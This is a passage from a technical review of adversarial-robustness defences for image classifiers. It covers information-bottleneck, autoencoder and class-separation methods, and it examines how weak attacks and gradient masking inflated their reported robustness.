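The KL term is zero only if every μ_j is 0 and every σ_j is 1. The code would then be pure noise with the same distribution for every picture. Averaged over pictures, the KL term is an upper limit on the information the code holds about the picture.

The noise makes this penalty harder to evade than the sum of squared features, which a network can shrink by halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's. Suppose a code with one entry places one class at +2 and the other at −2, with σ = 1. The KL term is then 2. Shrinking the means and σ tenfold, to ±0.2 and 0.1, leaves the classes just as distinct but lowers the term only to 1.83. The best scale lowers it to 0.80. To lower it further, the network has to make the two classes overlap more, which loses information.

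### Would the attacker's signal be lost too?

Alemi and colleagues expected VIB to resist attacks because it maps each picture to a distribution of codes. The noise in this encoding should make it hard for a small, idiosyncratic change to the pixels to pass through the bottleneck.

Compressing the code does not by itself guarantee robustness. The predicted label of an ordinary undefended network, treated as a code, holds at most 3.3 bits about the picture. That is about as compressed as a useful code can be, yet every adversarial example that fooled the network still changes it. Mutual information measures how much the code reveals about the picture on average, not how far a pixel has to change before the code does. The KL term controls the gap between classes relative to the noise, but nothing in the loss stops a small pixel change from moving μ(x) across that gap.

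The penalty also applies only to training images. Attacked images look similar but come from a different distribution, and the encoder may treat them quite differently. Compression could still help if the network discards the details that attackers exploit, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### The results of 2016

For MNIST, the encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and a code of 256 entries. With β = 10⁻³, VIB had an error rate of 1.13% on clean digits, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network and 1.34% for one trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The best values of β were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², where the code held roughly 10 to 100 bits.

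Alemi and colleagues ran FGSM on the first 1,000 test digits, with three trained models for each value of β. They averaged the predictions over 12 sampled codes so that the attacker got a consistent gradient. All models had over 98.4% accuracy on clean digits. Under FGSM, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to about 5% at a perturbation size of 0.35 and 1% at 0.5, while the dropout network's fell to about 16% and 5%. VIB was more accurate than both, and its advantage grew with β.

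The paper plots this advantage as a ratio to the ordinary network's accuracy, which makes it look large even though a tenfold improvement on 1% is only 10%. The budgets are also ambiguous, because the networks received pixel values from −1 to 1 and the paper does not state which scale ε refers to. If ε refers to the −1 to 1 scale, a budget of 0.5 is only 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale.

The second attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses an optimiser to find the smallest change to the pixels, in Euclidean length, that alters the label. It fooled the ordinary and dropout networks on every digit, but VIB kept a significant part of its accuracy over a fairly wide range of β. When the attacker tried to turn zeros into ones, the search often ran out of iterations without succeeding.

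This evidence is weaker than it looked at the time, because the Carlini-Wagner attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and the failure of an unlimited attack is a warning sign of gradient masking.

Compression also does not easily explain why VIB was surprisingly robust to the same attack even as β approached zero, where the loss barely penalises information in the code. Alemi and colleagues suggested that a Gaussian code followed by a softmax behaves roughly like a quadratic classifier, which can be more robust than a linear one. However, the quadratic part of their formula is proportional to the noise variance, and they found that training shrinks this variance towards zero as β approaches zero. Removing the noise at test time also made no noticeable difference. If neither compression nor noise was needed, the attack itself may have been failing.

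On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues put the bottleneck on top of features from a pretrained network. With β = 0.01, the code held about 45 bits per picture and the classifier was 80.12% accurate, compared with 78.75% for a similar network without a bottleneck. They then used a Carlini-Wagner attack to try to make 30 pictures be classified as soccer balls. It always succeeded on the networks without a bottleneck, but only 17 times on the network with one. They call this partial robustness, since the network with the bottleneck still mislabelled all 30 attacked pictures.

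The attacker needed larger changes against VIB, with an average Euclidean length of 43.3, compared with 14.4 for the original network and 6.5 for the similar network without a bottleneck. The drop from 14.4 to 6.5 shows that the added layers, or whitening the features before them, made the classifier easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin's linear experiments with whitened data showed the same vulnerability.

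### The 2021 re-examination

Alemi later retested the method with Korshunova, Stutz and other colleagues. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021), they attacked VIB and a newer version, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB). CEB replaces the single prior with one Gaussian per class and fixes the variance of the noise at 1. A 2020 paper had reported that CEB outperformed adversarial training under PGD without losing clean accuracy.

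The MNIST experiments followed the original architecture, with ten networks trained for each value of β and attack budgets on the 0 to 1 scale. The large gains under FGSM reappeared, but the best β was 0.01 instead of 0.1, and removing the noise at test time now changed the results.

The FGSM results alone gave reason to doubt the gains. VIB networks still scored above the 10% expected from guessing at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit grey, so FGSM must have missed perturbations that would have fooled them.

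Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.2, increasing the number of random starting points. With enough restarts, the accuracy of the VIB networks fell to zero, because the restarts found adversarial examples that a single run often missed. At a budget of 0.1, VIB could prove less robust than the undefended network when PGD used restarts.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-18 encoder followed by the same layers as on MNIST. The first attack was standard PGD with 20 steps and one start. Under this attack, some of the ordinary control networks, which had no bottleneck and no defence, beat the 45.8% that an earlier paper had reported for an adversarially trained network. These control networks were not robust, so the attack was clearly unreliable on networks trained this way.

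The strongest test combined three attacks:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and 5 restarts.
2. Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio, with 100 steps and 5 restarts.
3. MultiTargeted, which tries each wrong class in turn and lowers the margin directly, with 200 steps and 10 restarts.

The undefended networks fell to 0% accuracy. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely with the random seed, and the best reached 15.8%, with clean accuracy above 90%. For comparison, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 50.0% under PGD.

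Plots of the loss around individual images help explain the failures. For the best CEB network, the cross-entropy was nearly flat over much of the box of allowed perturbations, so an attack on that loss had little gradient to follow. Korshunova and colleagues contrast this with adversarially trained networks, whose loss surfaces are typically smooth but not flat.

Korshunova and colleagues conclude that gradient obfuscation probably inflated the earlier results and that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence. The evidence is close to decisive for VIB on MNIST, where accuracy fell to zero at a budget of 0.2. It is less clear for CEB on CIFAR-10, where some networks did significantly better than the undefended ones under the strongest attack, but nobody could explain why the others did not. All three attacks also rely on gradients, which makes them weak when the loss is flat, so the best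 network's true accuracy under attack may be below 15.8%. Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks add any robustness over an undefended network.

They also built a small problem in which the ideal bottleneck would be robust. The label is either +1 or −1. The first feature always has the same sign as the label and can be as large as 10, while the second has the right sign only 90% of the time and is never larger than 1. The sign of the first feature, a single bit, predicts the label perfectly. A trained VIB classifier still relied partly on the second feature, and shifting that feature by 1 was enough to cause errors. The usual approximations in training may be the cause, but the example shows that training with a loss whose optimum is robust does not always produce a robust network.

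### Later bottlenecks and their checks

*Adversarial Information Bottleneck* appeared a few months before the re-examination and so could not respond to it. In this paper, Zhai and Zhang (2021) dropped the Gaussian noise and estimated the mutual information with a second network T:

I(x; c) = max over T of { E[T(x, c)] − log E′[exp(T(x, c))] }

The first average runs over pictures paired with their own codes, and the second over pictures paired with codes from other pictures. If T can distinguish the two kinds of pair, the code must hold information about the picture. T learns to make the estimate as large as possible, while the encoder learns to make it small. The word "adversarial" in the name refers to these opposing objectives, not to attacked pictures, which training doesn't use.

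The method, AIB, has a clear lead under FGSM on MNIST but a mixed record on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 7.9% | 25.1% | 6.0% |
| Dropout | 36.1% | 46.5% | 14.5% |
| VIB | 16.4% | 38.7% | 16.0% |
| AIB | 72.1% | 41.8% | 23.0% |

Zhai and Zhang write that AIB performed best across all datasets and attacks, but dropout beat it on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget. Dropout also beat VIB on MNIST, whereas Alemi and colleagues had found the reverse. Rankings that change this easily are a reason to doubt that FGSM measures a stable property of the networks.

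The strongest attack tested was DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. On CIFAR-10, it needed an average change of length 1.40 to fool AIB, 1.02 to fool the dropout network and 0.50 to fool the unregularised one. DeepFool depends on the same local gradients as FGSM, so gradient masking would also make these changes longer. Without tests using PGD, restarts or a gradient-free attack, we can't tell from these results whether AIB is robust or only masks its gradients.

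A direct reply to the re-examination came from Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*. They argue that a bottleneck leaves robust features, such as an object's shape, tangled up with fragile ones, such as its background. Their method, CausalIB, adds noise r_i to the features and measures the change in the output per unit of noise,

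w_i = (output with noise r_i − output without noise) / r_i

It then penalises differences between w_i and w_j for different draws. It interprets the noise as an instrumental variable, a statistical tool for separating a cause from hidden influences. Whether or not that interpretation is sound, the penalty favours an output that responds to noise in the features at a constant rate, which makes the last part of the network closer to linear.

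They tested it on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an older convolutional network, at a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.1% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| VIB | 91.9% | 41.9% | 22.8% | 18.6% |
| CausalIB | 91.8% | 54.1% | 35.9% | 28.7% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 85.4% | 65.9% | 61.2% | – |

AutoAttack includes a gradient-free search, so 28.7% is much better evidence than anything Zhai and Zhang reported. CausalIB reached 34.7% with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. These figures suggest that the method may provide some real robustness, although Hua and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training still performs better on CIFAR-10.

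Their case against gradient obfuscation is weaker. They list four checks, but two of them are the same: PGD should succeed more often than FGSM. The third is that white-box attacks should succeed more often than black-box ones. Under PGD, CausalIB's accuracy was 35.9% in the white-box test and 36.0% in the black-box test, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Under FGSM, VIB's accuracy was lower in the black-box test (39.4%) than in the white-box test (41.9%). CausalIB does pass the fourth check, which is that accuracy falls to the level of guessing or below as the attack budget grows.

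None of the checks involved running PGD from many random starts, the test that had exposed VIB's weakness. Hua and colleagues also do not mention averaging gradients over the network's noise, which Popovic and colleagues found essential for testing a noisy defence. The attack that Hua and colleagues call adaptive is a 20-step version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, with no changes designed for CausalIB.

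Other figures in the paper raise doubts about its attacks. Accuracy on MNIST under AutoAttack was high, at 95.1%, but the perturbation budget was 8/255, about a tenth of the usual 0.3, and even the undefended network scored 56.0%. On CIFAR-10, 61.2% under PGD would be an extraordinary result for an adversarially trained AlexNet, well above the figure for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's much more capable ResNet-18. The 20-step attack was probably weaker than theirs. CausalIB's 28.7% is therefore best treated as an upper limit until the method is tested against an attack designed for it.

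### Autoencoders as regularisers

Adding an autoencoder to a classifier trains one short code for both classification and reconstruction. The hope is that this code will describe the visible object and leave less room for odd features that only help with classification, even though reconstruction favours keeping information and so might seem to oppose the bottleneck.

Duan, Min and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Deep Autoencoding Regularization for Robust Image Classification*, split the code into two parts, inspired by evidence that monkeys' brains represent the shape and appearance of faces separately. One decoder uses the appearance code to produce an undistorted picture. A second uses the geometric code to produce a displacement for every pixel, and these displacements warp the first decoder's picture into the final reconstruction. The training loss is

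cross-entropy + λ · ‖reconstruction − picture‖

The classifier receives both codes, and the decoders are needed only during training. On CIFAR-10, the regulariser lowered the error of a 110-layer ResNet on clean images from 8.5% to 8.2%.

Duan and colleagues report that it improved on the plain network by 15% to 37% in relative terms under FGSM. The share of images that survived the attack rose from 70.5% to 81.0% at the smallest budget and from 40.7% to 55.6% at the largest, gains of about 10 and 15 percentage points. The budgets ran from 0.1 to 0.5, but they probably refer to normalised pixel values and so cannot be compared directly with 8/255.

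They also ran the basic iterative method with two and three steps. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower figures are better for the defence.

| Attack | Plain, ε = 0.1 | With autoencoder, ε = 0.1 | Plain, ε = 0.5 | With autoencoder, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 29.5% | 19.0% | 59.3% | 44.4% |
| Two steps | 40.3% | 24.7% | 88.4% | 86.7% |
| Three steps | 47.4% | 34.6% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

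At the largest budget, one extra step cut the advantage from 14.9 points to 1.7. At the smallest budget, the advantage remained after all three steps, but a three-step attack is a very weak test, and it was the strongest white-box attack in the paper. Duan and colleagues observed no noticeable advantage against adversarial examples transferred from another network.

The MNIST results show more directly that FGSM was missing adversarial examples. At a budget of 0.2, FGSM fooled the regularised network on 12.3% of digits, while three iterated steps with ε = 0.05 fooled it on 34.7%. Even if ε was the size of each step, the total change was at most 0.15, which is within FGSM's budget. FGSM therefore found only about a third of the vulnerable digits. The network was also still 61.5% accurate under FGSM at 0.5. Duan and colleagues present this as an advantage over a competing defence, but if the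 budget is on the 0 to 1 scale, it is the same warning sign that Korshunova and colleagues found in VIB.

Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, used a stronger attack from the start. Their model combines an autoencoder, a classifier and a noisy Gaussian code of 100 entries. Besides the classification and reconstruction errors, training minimises

β · |KL(p(c | x) ‖ r(c)) − C|

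VIB pushes the KL term towards zero, while this penalty pushes it towards a chosen value C, the capacity of the code. Varying C is therefore a fairly direct test of whether keeping less information makes a network more robust.

Maggipinto and colleagues attacked the model using PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 and perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They found no particular relationship between capacity and accuracy under attack. On Fashion-MNIST, two values of C did better against small perturbations, but one of them, C = 0.01, left so little capacity that clean accuracy was also low. They conclude that the model is no more robust than usual. PGD without restarts can easily overstate robustness, which makes this negative result more convincing.

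They then added an L1 penalty to the weights of the classifier that reads the code. Autoencoders of this kind tend to assign different properties of a picture, such as shape and shade, to different entries of the code. A sparse classifier would use only the few entries it needed, leaving the attacker fewer targets. The penalty did not help. It directly limits an L∞ attacker in logistic regression on raw pixels, but here the weights act on the code, and the encoder can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the few entries the classifier uses.

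When an attack made the classifier classify a 0 as a 6, the decoder's reconstruction also looked like a 6. The attack had moved the latent code into the region that represents another digit, so the weakness was in the encoder and not just in the final layers.

This does make attacks easier to notice, because the reconstruction no longer resembles the input image. A simple detector based on the reconstruction error was correct well over 70% of the time on Fashion-MNIST with a suitable capacity, and did very well on MNIST. But the attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to keep the reconstruction error low, but the experiments did not test this.

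### Matching the codes to a prior

The ER-Classifier, from *Towards Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Regularization*, has no decoder and compares all the codes with the prior at once. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the codes of images from random samples of the prior, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The researchers also tried a KL penalty in place of the discriminator, but could not get it and the classification loss to converge together.

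The codes have only 4 entries for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. To choose these lengths, the researchers estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension and then tested nearby values under L∞ PGD. The estimate was close for CIFAR-10, at 17, but much too high for MNIST, at 13. Under the same attack, a standard Gaussian prior did slightly better than a uniform or heavy-tailed Cauchy prior, perhaps because it concentrates the codes in a smaller region.

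Matching the prior is a looser constraint than VIB's penalty. VIB compares each picture's distribution with the prior, whereas the discriminator compares only the overall distribution of codes across many pictures. Two pictures could swap codes without changing that overall distribution, so the constraint does not prevent a small pixel change from moving a picture's code far.

The full ER-Classifier also trains on PGD examples, using the same budgets and step counts as the adversarially trained networks. The researchers report that it outperforms those networks, and they plot the loss surface on CIFAR-10 to show that gradient masking is not the reason. The surface is smooth for both methods, which is more reassuring than CEB's flat surfaces. However, adversarial training tends to produce smooth surfaces, and the plots cover only two directions in a 3,072-dimensional input space. The PGD results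 without adversarial training are more informative about the regulariser itself, although PGD alone could not have exposed the kind of failure that restarts and other losses revealed in the information bottleneck.

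## Separating the classes in feature space

Compressing the latent code limits how much information it can hold, but does not keep the classes a safe distance apart. Other methods increase that distance directly by pulling the features of each class into a tight cluster and pushing the clusters apart. The aim is to prevent any small change to the pixels from moving an image's features from one cluster to another.

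Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* that adversarial examples exist mainly because ordinary training leaves the classes too close together in feature space. Their remedy, the prototype conformity loss, gave large gains in accuracy under FGSM and smaller ones under iterated attacks. Both gains almost disappeared in a later test with AutoAttack.

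### A centre for every class

The loss gives each class k a prototype w_k, a point in feature space that the network learns along with its weights. For a picture with features h and true class y, out of K classes, it is

‖h − w_y‖ − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{k≠y} (‖h − w_k‖ + ‖w_y − w_k‖)

The first term pulls the features towards their own centre. The terms in the sum push the features away from the other centres and the centres away from each other. Training adds this loss to the usual cross-entropy.

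Mustafa and colleagues also use a loss to separate the classes, but apply it at several depths. In their CIFAR-10 network, a 110-layer ResNet, they apply it at three points in the later layers. They train the network for 200 epochs on cross-entropy alone, then for 300 on the combined loss. At test time, the network can choose the class with the nearest centre or use an ordinary softmax, and the two rules performed equally well.

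### Separation has to beat displacement

The argument for the loss starts with all the pictures within the attacker's budget, which the network maps to a region of feature space around the original picture's features. If the regions of two pictures from different classes overlap, some allowed change to one picture gives it the same features as an altered version of the other, and the classifier must get one of them wrong. Mustafa and colleagues therefore propose a safe margin. If no allowed change moves the features by more than λ, and the closest pictures of different classes are more than 2λ apart in feature space, the attacker cannot move either picture across a boundary halfway between them.

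This reasoning is sound, but the loss does not include λ. Suppose the class centres are 10 apart and a picture's features lie exactly on its own centre. The boundary is then 5 away, so an attack that moves the features by 6 can flip the prediction. If every feature and every centre is doubled, the centres are 20 apart, the same attack moves the features by 12, and the prediction can still flip. The prototype conformity loss, however, has fallen from −20 to −40. Training can therefore lower the loss by stretching the feature space, without improving robustness. Robustness depends on the displacement divided by the separation between centres, which is 0.6 in both cases and must be below 0.5 to rule out a flip.

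The further apart the class centres are, the more the features must change between pictures of different classes. If the pixels of two such pictures differ by at most 0.8, the straight line between them is about 25 steps of 8/255 long. Along that line, the features must move a distance of 10, from one centre to the other. If they moved evenly, each step would shift them by only 0.4, so a robust network is quite possible. But the loss depends only on the features of the training pictures, so it is just as low for a network whose features stay still along most of the line and jump by 6 within a single step of one end.

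An attacker can test how far a picture's features can be moved by trying to match the features of another picture. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this to a CIFAR-10 defence that classified pictures by features from a VGG network, a common convolutional design. They chose a clean picture from another class and searched for an altered input whose features were as close as possible to that picture's. The attack succeeded every time, so it could evidently move those features far enough to change the classification.

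### Results under FGSM and ten-step attacks

The original experiments on CIFAR-10 used a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The table gives accuracy for the ordinary network, for the network with the new loss, and for two networks that also trained on attacked images.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | Basic iterative method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.8% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
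| With prototype loss | 90.5% | 67.7% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
| With prototype loss and FGSM training | 91.3% | 75.8% | 45.9% | 42.5% |
| With prototype loss and PGD training | 91.9% | 74.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% |

Without adversarial training, the loss added 46 points of accuracy under FGSM and 27 under PGD, the stronger attack. With the loss at the last feature layer alone, accuracy was 47.0% under FGSM and 13.6% under PGD. Applying it at two more layers added about 21 points under FGSM and 14 under PGD, which widened the gap between the two. At the first layer alone, the loss reduced clean accuracy to 74.3% and gave no protection against PGD.

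The iterated attacks were rather weak. Each took ten steps of one tenth of the budget. An attack that starts from the original picture reaches a corner of the box only if no pixel changes direction during the ten steps. If it starts from a random point, many corners are out of reach, because a pixel that begins at +0.5ε can get no lower than −0.5ε. Tramèr and colleagues found the same settings in another defence and suspected that the attacks had not converged.

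The adversarial training results also call for caution. Training on attacked images usually lowers accuracy on clean ones, but here clean accuracy rose from 90.5% to 91.9%. On MNIST, at the usual perturbation budget of 0.3, the network trained with both the prototype loss and PGD scored 39.8% under ten-step PGD. Croce and Hein measured 88.5% under AutoAttack, a much harder test, for a well-known network trained with PGD but without the prototype loss. The two networks differ in other ways, so the loss may not explain the whole gap, but on this evidence the combination was far worse than ordinary adversarial training. The 2019 paper's MNIST comparison does not include the network that Croce and Hein tested.

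Mustafa and colleagues tested an attack adapted to their defence, which had access to the learned centres and maximised the prototype loss together with the cross-entropy. Accuracy under PGD fell only slightly, from 27.2% to 27.1% for the network without adversarial training and from 46.7% to 44.8% for the one trained on PGD. They also argued that the defence did not mask gradients, since iterated attacks beat FGSM, white-box attacks beat transferred ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew.

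### The AutoAttack result

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks, including one from the 2019 paper. That network's accuracy at 8/255 was 0.28%, compared with a published figure of 32.32%, and its clean accuracy was 89.16%. These numbers don't exactly match any row above, so it is uncertain which version they tested, but the published figure is closest to the results without adversarial training.

Auto-PGD alone, on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, reduced accuracy to 8.2%. It maximised the same loss as the original evaluation, so a hundred steps and a better choice of step size were enough to remove most of the claimed robustness. Targeted Auto-PGD, which aims at each wrong class in turn, reduced accuracy to 1.1%, and the targeted FAB attack reduced it to 0.7%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 33.9%.

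Gradients were therefore still useful for finding adversarial examples, so the defence passed the masking checks legitimately. The attacks had stopped too early, and an attacker could push the features of nearly every picture across the boundary, however far apart the centres were. Plots in the 2019 paper show the features of attacked pictures landing among those of their own class, but these plots show only how far one attack moved the features.

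If the network that Croce and Hein tested had no adversarial training, the adversarially trained versions still have no independent test. The published 46.7% for the best of these was measured with the same ten-step attack.

### Fixing the centres in advance

The prototype loss derives from the centre loss of 2016, which penalises the squared distance between an image's features and the centre of its class. The centre loss must be combined with cross-entropy, which keeps the classes apart. Without cross-entropy, training could reduce the loss to zero by moving all the features and centres to the same point, because the centres move with the features.

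Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, removed that need by choosing the centres before training and never moving them. They place the centres as far apart as possible for a given scale. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, or MMC, is then simply

½ ‖h(x) − μ_y‖²

where μ_y is the fixed centre for class y, and the network predicts the class with the nearest centre. Unlike the prototype loss, it gains nothing from stretching the feature space, because the centres can't move. A fixed scale still does not limit how far an attack can move the features.

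Unlike Mustafa and colleagues, Pang and colleagues were motivated by earlier findings that robust training can require far more examples than ordinary training. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so moving a picture's features outwards can always reduce the loss a little further. Pang and colleagues show that this tends to scatter the features thinly through the space. They hoped that packing the features around fixed centres would supply enough examples in each neighbourhood for the network to learn reliable predictions there.

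Packing the features closer together does not obviously make a network resist the attack, because the attacker changes the pictures, and the pictures remain as far apart as before. A network could map every training picture of a dog to the same point in feature space and still give erratic outputs for the unseen pictures in between.

Pang and colleagues reported improved robustness even under what they called strong adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues disputed that description because they found that the evaluation relied on standard attacks such as PGD, which maximised a cross-entropy loss. In this loss, the logit for each class was minus the distance from the features to that class's centre. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the outputs were heavily saturated.

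Dividing the logits by a large constant, the usual cure for saturation, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax altogether. For each wrong class i in turn, their attack minimised

‖h(x) − μ_i‖²

so that the features moved straight towards the chosen centre. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell below 0.5%.

Aiming at a particular wrong centre matters because moving away from the correct one may not change the label. Suppose the correct centre is at 0 on a line, the wrong centre is at 10, and a picture's features are at 0. Moving the features 6 to the left leaves them nearer to the correct centre, so the label stays the same. Moving them 6 to the right brings them within 4 of the wrong centre and changes the label. Both moves end at the same distance from the correct centre, so an attack that only maximises that distance does not favour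 the second.

Croce and Hein reached the same conclusion with AutoAttack, and also tested a version of MMC with adversarial training. The table compares both versions with the standard PGD-trained network, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Published robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC | 93.5% | 31.4% | 89.5% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
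| MMC with adversarial training | 80.9% | 55.0% | 57.1% | 49.7% | 43.5% |
| PGD training alone | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

A hundred-step attack on the cross-entropy loss barely reduced the plain MMC network's accuracy, while a search without gradients cut it to 35.8%. This difference is due to gradient masking, which the prototype network largely lacked. The prototype network had been tested with attacks that were too short, and the MMC network with attacks on the wrong loss. Both networks separated the classes well on clean pictures, but attacks could still push pictures across the gap between classes.

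With adversarial training, MMC kept 43.5%, about the same as PGD training alone. The comparison may disadvantage MMC, which used a small ResNet-32, while PGD training used a much larger WideResNet. But a ResNet-18 trained with single-step attacks and a random start scored 43.2% in the same evaluation without any centre loss, so the fixed centres seem to have contributed little. Tramèr and colleagues observe more generally that many defences combined with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone, because the defence weakens the attack used in training.

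### Gaussian clusters on a simplex

In *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training*, Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2023) went further by specifying the shape of each cluster as well as its centre. The latent space has one dimension per class. The target for class i is a Gaussian distribution centred 70 units from the origin along axis i, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centres form a regular simplex, so each is the same distance from every other, about 99 units. The classifier predicts the class with the largest coordinate.

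The loss, GCCS, compares these targets with the statistics of each training batch. If the features of class i have mean m_i and covariance matrix Σ_i in the batch, and there are D classes, the main penalty for that class is

‖m_i − 70e_i‖² + tr(Σ_i) − log|Σ_i| − D

where e_i is a list with a one for class i and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is zero when the mean and covariance match the target exactly. A further term, based on the kurtosis, controls how heavy the tails of each cloud are. The method is cheap, and on MNIST it added 2% to the training time.

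Ali and colleagues measured separation as the typical distance between images of different classes, divided by the typical distance within a class. If training met its targets exactly with ten classes, this ratio would be about 22. On MNIST it was 18.5, compared with 3.1 for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with a large Shake-Shake network, it was 9.2, compared with 2.7 for cross-entropy. With a ResNet-18, it was only 2.9, compared with 1.7.

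These changes improve the geometry of clean images, but the ratio's denominator measures the natural variation between images of the same class, not the displacement an attacker can cause. A network can give two different photographs of cats the same features and still produce very different features when a pattern found in neither photograph is added.

The white-box tests were FGSM, five-step PGD, a five-step attack targeting one other class, DeepFool, and an attack that changes one pixel at a time. The L∞ budget was relative to the largest value in the image, so dark images got a smaller budget than usual. On MNIST the maximum was 0.10, a third of the usual figure. GCCS did better than the competing methods throughout. On CIFAR-10 it was about 85% accurate under five-step PGD at a budget of 0.04, without adversarial training.

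That figure is suspiciously high. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's evaluation, which was trained adversarially with extra unlabelled images, scored 59.5% at the smaller perturbation budget of 8/255.

The same paper's results for SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's response to small random changes, strengthen the doubt. At a budget of 0.02, SPSA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 57.9% for GCCS and 21.8% for the cross-entropy network. Ali and colleagues present GCCS's clear lead as further evidence of robustness. But a black-box attack with half the budget apparently found far more adversarial examples than white-box PGD, which is a classic sign of masking. The two results may come from different networks, however, because the 85% must be for the Shake-Shake network (the ResNet-18 was only 83% accurate on clean pictures) and the paper does not name the network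 that SPSA attacked.

The loss used in the attacks may be part of the problem. Ali and colleagues describe an attacker who maximises the loss over a batch of 100 pictures. If this was the GCCS loss, it was a poor objective, because moving a picture's features from 70 to 140 along their own axis increases the penalty enormously but makes the correct class win by a wider margin. The five-step targeted attack avoids this fault, but its only target was the next class in the list.

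The comparison with adversarial training is weak as well. The baseline was an already trained network, trained for 100 more epochs on FGSM images with a budget of 0.03. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed at almost the same budget. Something similar may have happened here, because adversarial training made the cross-entropy networks *less* resistant to DeepFool on CIFAR-10. The average robustness score fell from 1.43 to 0.48 with ResNet-18 and from 0.27 to 0.06 with the Shake-Shake network. Beating these baselines would not show that GCCS is as robust as a network with proper adversarial training.

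The attack that broke MMC would be easy to run on GCCS, whose centres are also fixed and known. It would target each wrong centre in turn, with many more steps and several random starts. The GCCS paper reports neither this attack nor AutoAttack, so the robustness of GCCS remains unproven.

### Training one layer at a time

The most recent method replaces the usual way of training a network. In Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, each hidden layer learns separately, using a loss computed from its own features, while the layers below it stay frozen. The geometric part of that loss is

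| d_F / d_B − α |

where d_F measures the squared distances between the features of pictures from different classes, and d_B does the same for pictures from the same class. The printed formula adds up all the pairs, but the paper describes the target α as a ratio of average distances, slightly above one. A fixed random readout supplies a cross-entropy term for each hidden layer, and the network learns its real classification layer at the end.

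Using a ratio fixes one fault of the prototype loss, because doubling every feature multiplies both distances by four and leaves the loss unchanged. The absolute value also penalises classes that are too far apart, so the target separation is modest, unlike in the other methods. In an experiment on handwritten zeros and ones, the target ratio was 1.1 for squared distances, or about 1.05 for ordinary distances. GCCS reached 18.5 on MNIST by a very similar measure. Networks trained with either method reportedly resist FGSM better than ordinarily trained ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness comes from keeping the classes far apart.

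Ren and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on shrunken, greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They attacked the networks with FGSM and Gaussian white noise, and averaged the results over ten runs. Accuracy fell more slowly for readouts from deeper layers, and a network trained end to end in the usual way was less robust. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. High accuracy at large budgets raises this score, whether the network is robust or the attack has failed.

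The noise test provides little evidence of robustness, because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out. FGSM chooses its changes to cause errors, but doing well under it doesn't establish robustness either. Networks with the prototype loss also did well under FGSM, and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one of them to almost zero.

Ren and colleagues base a second argument for robustness on how the features vary across pictures. They rank the directions in feature space by variance and find that, in the tail of the ranking, the variance falls off faster than in an ordinarily trained network. They interpret this as a smoother representation and compare it with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. But they measured variation between natural pictures. Tanay and Griffin showed with their tilted boundaries that an attacker can exploit directions in which natural pictures hardly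 vary, so an attack could still move the features far along the directions where Ren and colleagues found little variance.

FGSM may also be unreliable here because the network's units all apply the tanh function, which flattens out as its output approaches −1 or 1. A unit in that range barely responds to small changes, and its gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. The main experiments do not include an iterated attack, random restarts or gradient-free search, any of which could reveal whether this happens and would take very little computation on networks this small.

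## Limiting how strongly features respond to the input

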